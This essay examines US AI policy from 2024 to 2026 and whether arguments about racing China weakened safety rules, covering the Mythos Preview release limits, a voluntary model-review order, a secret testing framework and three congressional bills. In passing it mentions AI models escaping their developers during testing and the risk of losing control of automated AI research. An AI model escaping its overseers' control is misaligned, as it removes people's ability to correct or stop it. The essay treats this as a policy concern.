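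Companies and politicians have also pointed to American leadership in AI to argue for rules. Anthropic cites China when arguing for tighter export controls. In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which included independent audits and reporting of serious incidents. He said it would protect Americans from catastrophe and keep the United States "the global leader in AI" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Because the leadership argument can support both a ban on state safety laws and a federal safety law, it does little by itself to settle which policy is better.

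### What changed after Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at hacking. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a change in the White House from this announcement. For months officials had dismissed concerns about AI and national security, and had mostly engaged with the subject by trying to override state laws. Mythos may not explain all of the change, since Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites a source who said that one plan for safety testing, led by the Pentagon, was in the works before the model came out.

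The clearest evidence for the critics comes from the following month, when Trump gave competition with China as his reason for stopping a safety measure, even though the measure was voluntary. On 21 May he called off an executive order on reviewing new models, hours before he was due to sign it. He said he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of the US lead: "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" (Fortune, 2026).

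Even in this case, it isn't entirely clear that concern about China caused the delay. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reported Trump's misgivings about China, but also that several technology executives couldn't attend the ceremony and that the reason for the delay remained uncertain. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) attributed the delay to the concern about China.

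The delay lasted 12 days. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Tom's Hardware notes that the draft he rejected had asked for 90. If worry about China caused all of that change, it reduced the time reviewers had with each model by up to 60 days, a large loss when they have to look for dangers nobody has seen before. But companies also had commercial reasons to want a shorter wait. According to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the order expressly ruled out using the framework to create a mandatory licensing system.

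The government soon had more control in practice than the order suggested. The National Security Agency and two civilian agencies were to design a secret test to decide which models the order covered. By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

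Concern for national security had therefore led to something close to what OpenAI called for in 2023 and Altman called disastrous in 2025. This is the best evidence that treating AI as a security matter doesn't have to make safety a lower priority.

Futerman was nevertheless right to worry about secrecy. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finalised its testing framework in August but had not released it. Conner points out that outsiders can't tell which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. They also can't check whether the tests cover loss of control. If the tests cover only hacking and weapons, a model capable of escaping from its developers could still pass.

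### Guardrails and the three bills

The more public part of the government's policy relies on promises. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord that six companies signed in September as a continuation of self-regulation. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes him as saying the force would ensure America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence".

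Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that Trump had ordered the executive branch to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The force's name therefore doesn't show that officials have accepted Aschenbrenner's argument, and from now on, how often they mention superintelligence will be nearly useless as evidence of what they believe.

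The force has since put some pressure on the companies. On 3 December its leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. A company that missed a deadline would be embarrassed and might lose favour with a government that influences who may use the company's models.

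Trump's remarks suggest he thinks competition with China limits how much the United States can regulate AI, but isn't always a reason to reject regulation. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

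Congress has begun to consider rules that would bind companies. By early December its members had put forward three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, and none of them would override stronger state laws. All would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, with a system for evaluating models and the power to block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences:

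- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which would largely write the administration's present approach into law.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

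The SAFE draft is the first of these proposals to deal directly with an intelligence explosion. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much computing power and other resources go into them, and require people to keep meaningful oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Unlike Aschenbrenner's plan, the draft would let officials slow companies down without first showing that China was two years behind.

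None of this is law, and the SAFE draft has only one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous work almost immediately. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, as Aschenbrenner now expects, 18 months could be most of the time available. Opponents will surely say that limits on growth would let China take the lead. Congress's response will test the critics' claim better than anything officials said in 2025.

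### What the public wants

Most Americans don't seem to think beating China is worth weaker safety rules. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Schmidt, surveyed more than 3,000 adults in spring 2025. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. But 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both safety rules and a US lead, and don't think they have to choose between them.

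In a 2024 poll of roughly 1,000 people by the AI Policy Institute, reported by Time, three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The institute campaigns for AI safety, and its wording probably increased support for the careful approach. The question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a respondent who cared only about national security could have picked it.

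More recently, a poll commissioned by Transformer found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown.

These polls show what people think, but not whether talk of a race changes their minds. To find out, researchers would have to show an argument about China to a randomly chosen half of their sample and ask everyone the same question about safety rules. If support were 65% among those who saw the argument and 80% among the rest, the argument would have had a large effect even though most people still wanted rules. The polls suggest that if race talk weakened American policy, it did so mainly by persuading officials or giving them an excuse, since voters weren't demanding less regulation.

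### A split among people worried about AI

The 2024 essays had a more obvious effect on people who already took the dangers of AI seriously. Karnofsky could give weight to both caution and competition, but once Aschenbrenner and Amodei proposed specific strategies for beating China, it became harder to avoid taking a side.

Some people want to stop developing more powerful AI. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares called for an international halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That October the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

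Others want careful developers in democracies to stay ahead, and many of them work at Anthropic. Karnofsky joined the company in early 2025. He had long thought that helping a careful developer might be worthwhile, so the move doesn't mean he had adopted Aschenbrenner's conclusions, but it does show how closely the two sides are connected. Hendrycks and his co-authors fit neither group well, because they want to deter every country, including the United States, from seeking sole control.

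People who care most about keeping a lead over China and people who want a halt both tend to support tight controls on advanced chips. The first group wants China to have fewer chips, while the second thinks a treaty would be easier to enforce if governments knew where the chips were. Both could also support a law like the SAFE draft. But if a Chinese laboratory caught up, those who want a halt would ask for a deal with China, while those focused on the lead might ask Congress to lift the limits.

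This disagreement predates the essays. Anthropic's founders had decided in 2021 that it was better to build powerful AI themselves than leave it to less careful people, and Yudkowsky had argued for a worldwide halt in 2023. The essays added a foreign opponent. A safety researcher could already criticise Anthropic for speeding up a race between companies, but from 2024 on the same criticism could sound like indifference to whether democracy or dictatorship won.

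### How much did the essays cause?

The commission's AGI recommendation is the decision most plausibly connected to the 2024 essays. It came five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, and Kuiken's reason for it was almost the same as the essay's. Ivanka Trump had recommended the essay on social media in September 2024, so people close to power had noticed it. But Altman had reportedly warned officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" as early as 2017, so the commissioners could have got the idea elsewhere.

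The essays are much harder to connect to what the government did. The chip controls, the plan for Biden's memorandum and Trump's promise to cancel Biden's order all came before the essays. Vance and Lutnick objected to regulation for reasons that would have applied even if China had no AI industry. The chip sales went against the essays' advice, and safety testing returned after a demonstration of what one model could do. Even in May 2026, when Trump put the lead over China ahead of a safety review, he was making an argument that Zuckerberg had prepared in 2018.

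The essays may still have made that older argument more persuasive by giving officials who already disliked regulation a more frightening reason to resist it. If so, they may also deserve some credit for the SAFE draft. Aschenbrenner told a wide audience that AI would soon do its own research and that people could lose control of it, and the draft's limits on automated research address that danger. Published records aren't enough to separate his influence from that of Mythos, the escapes during testing or the many other people who gave the same warning.
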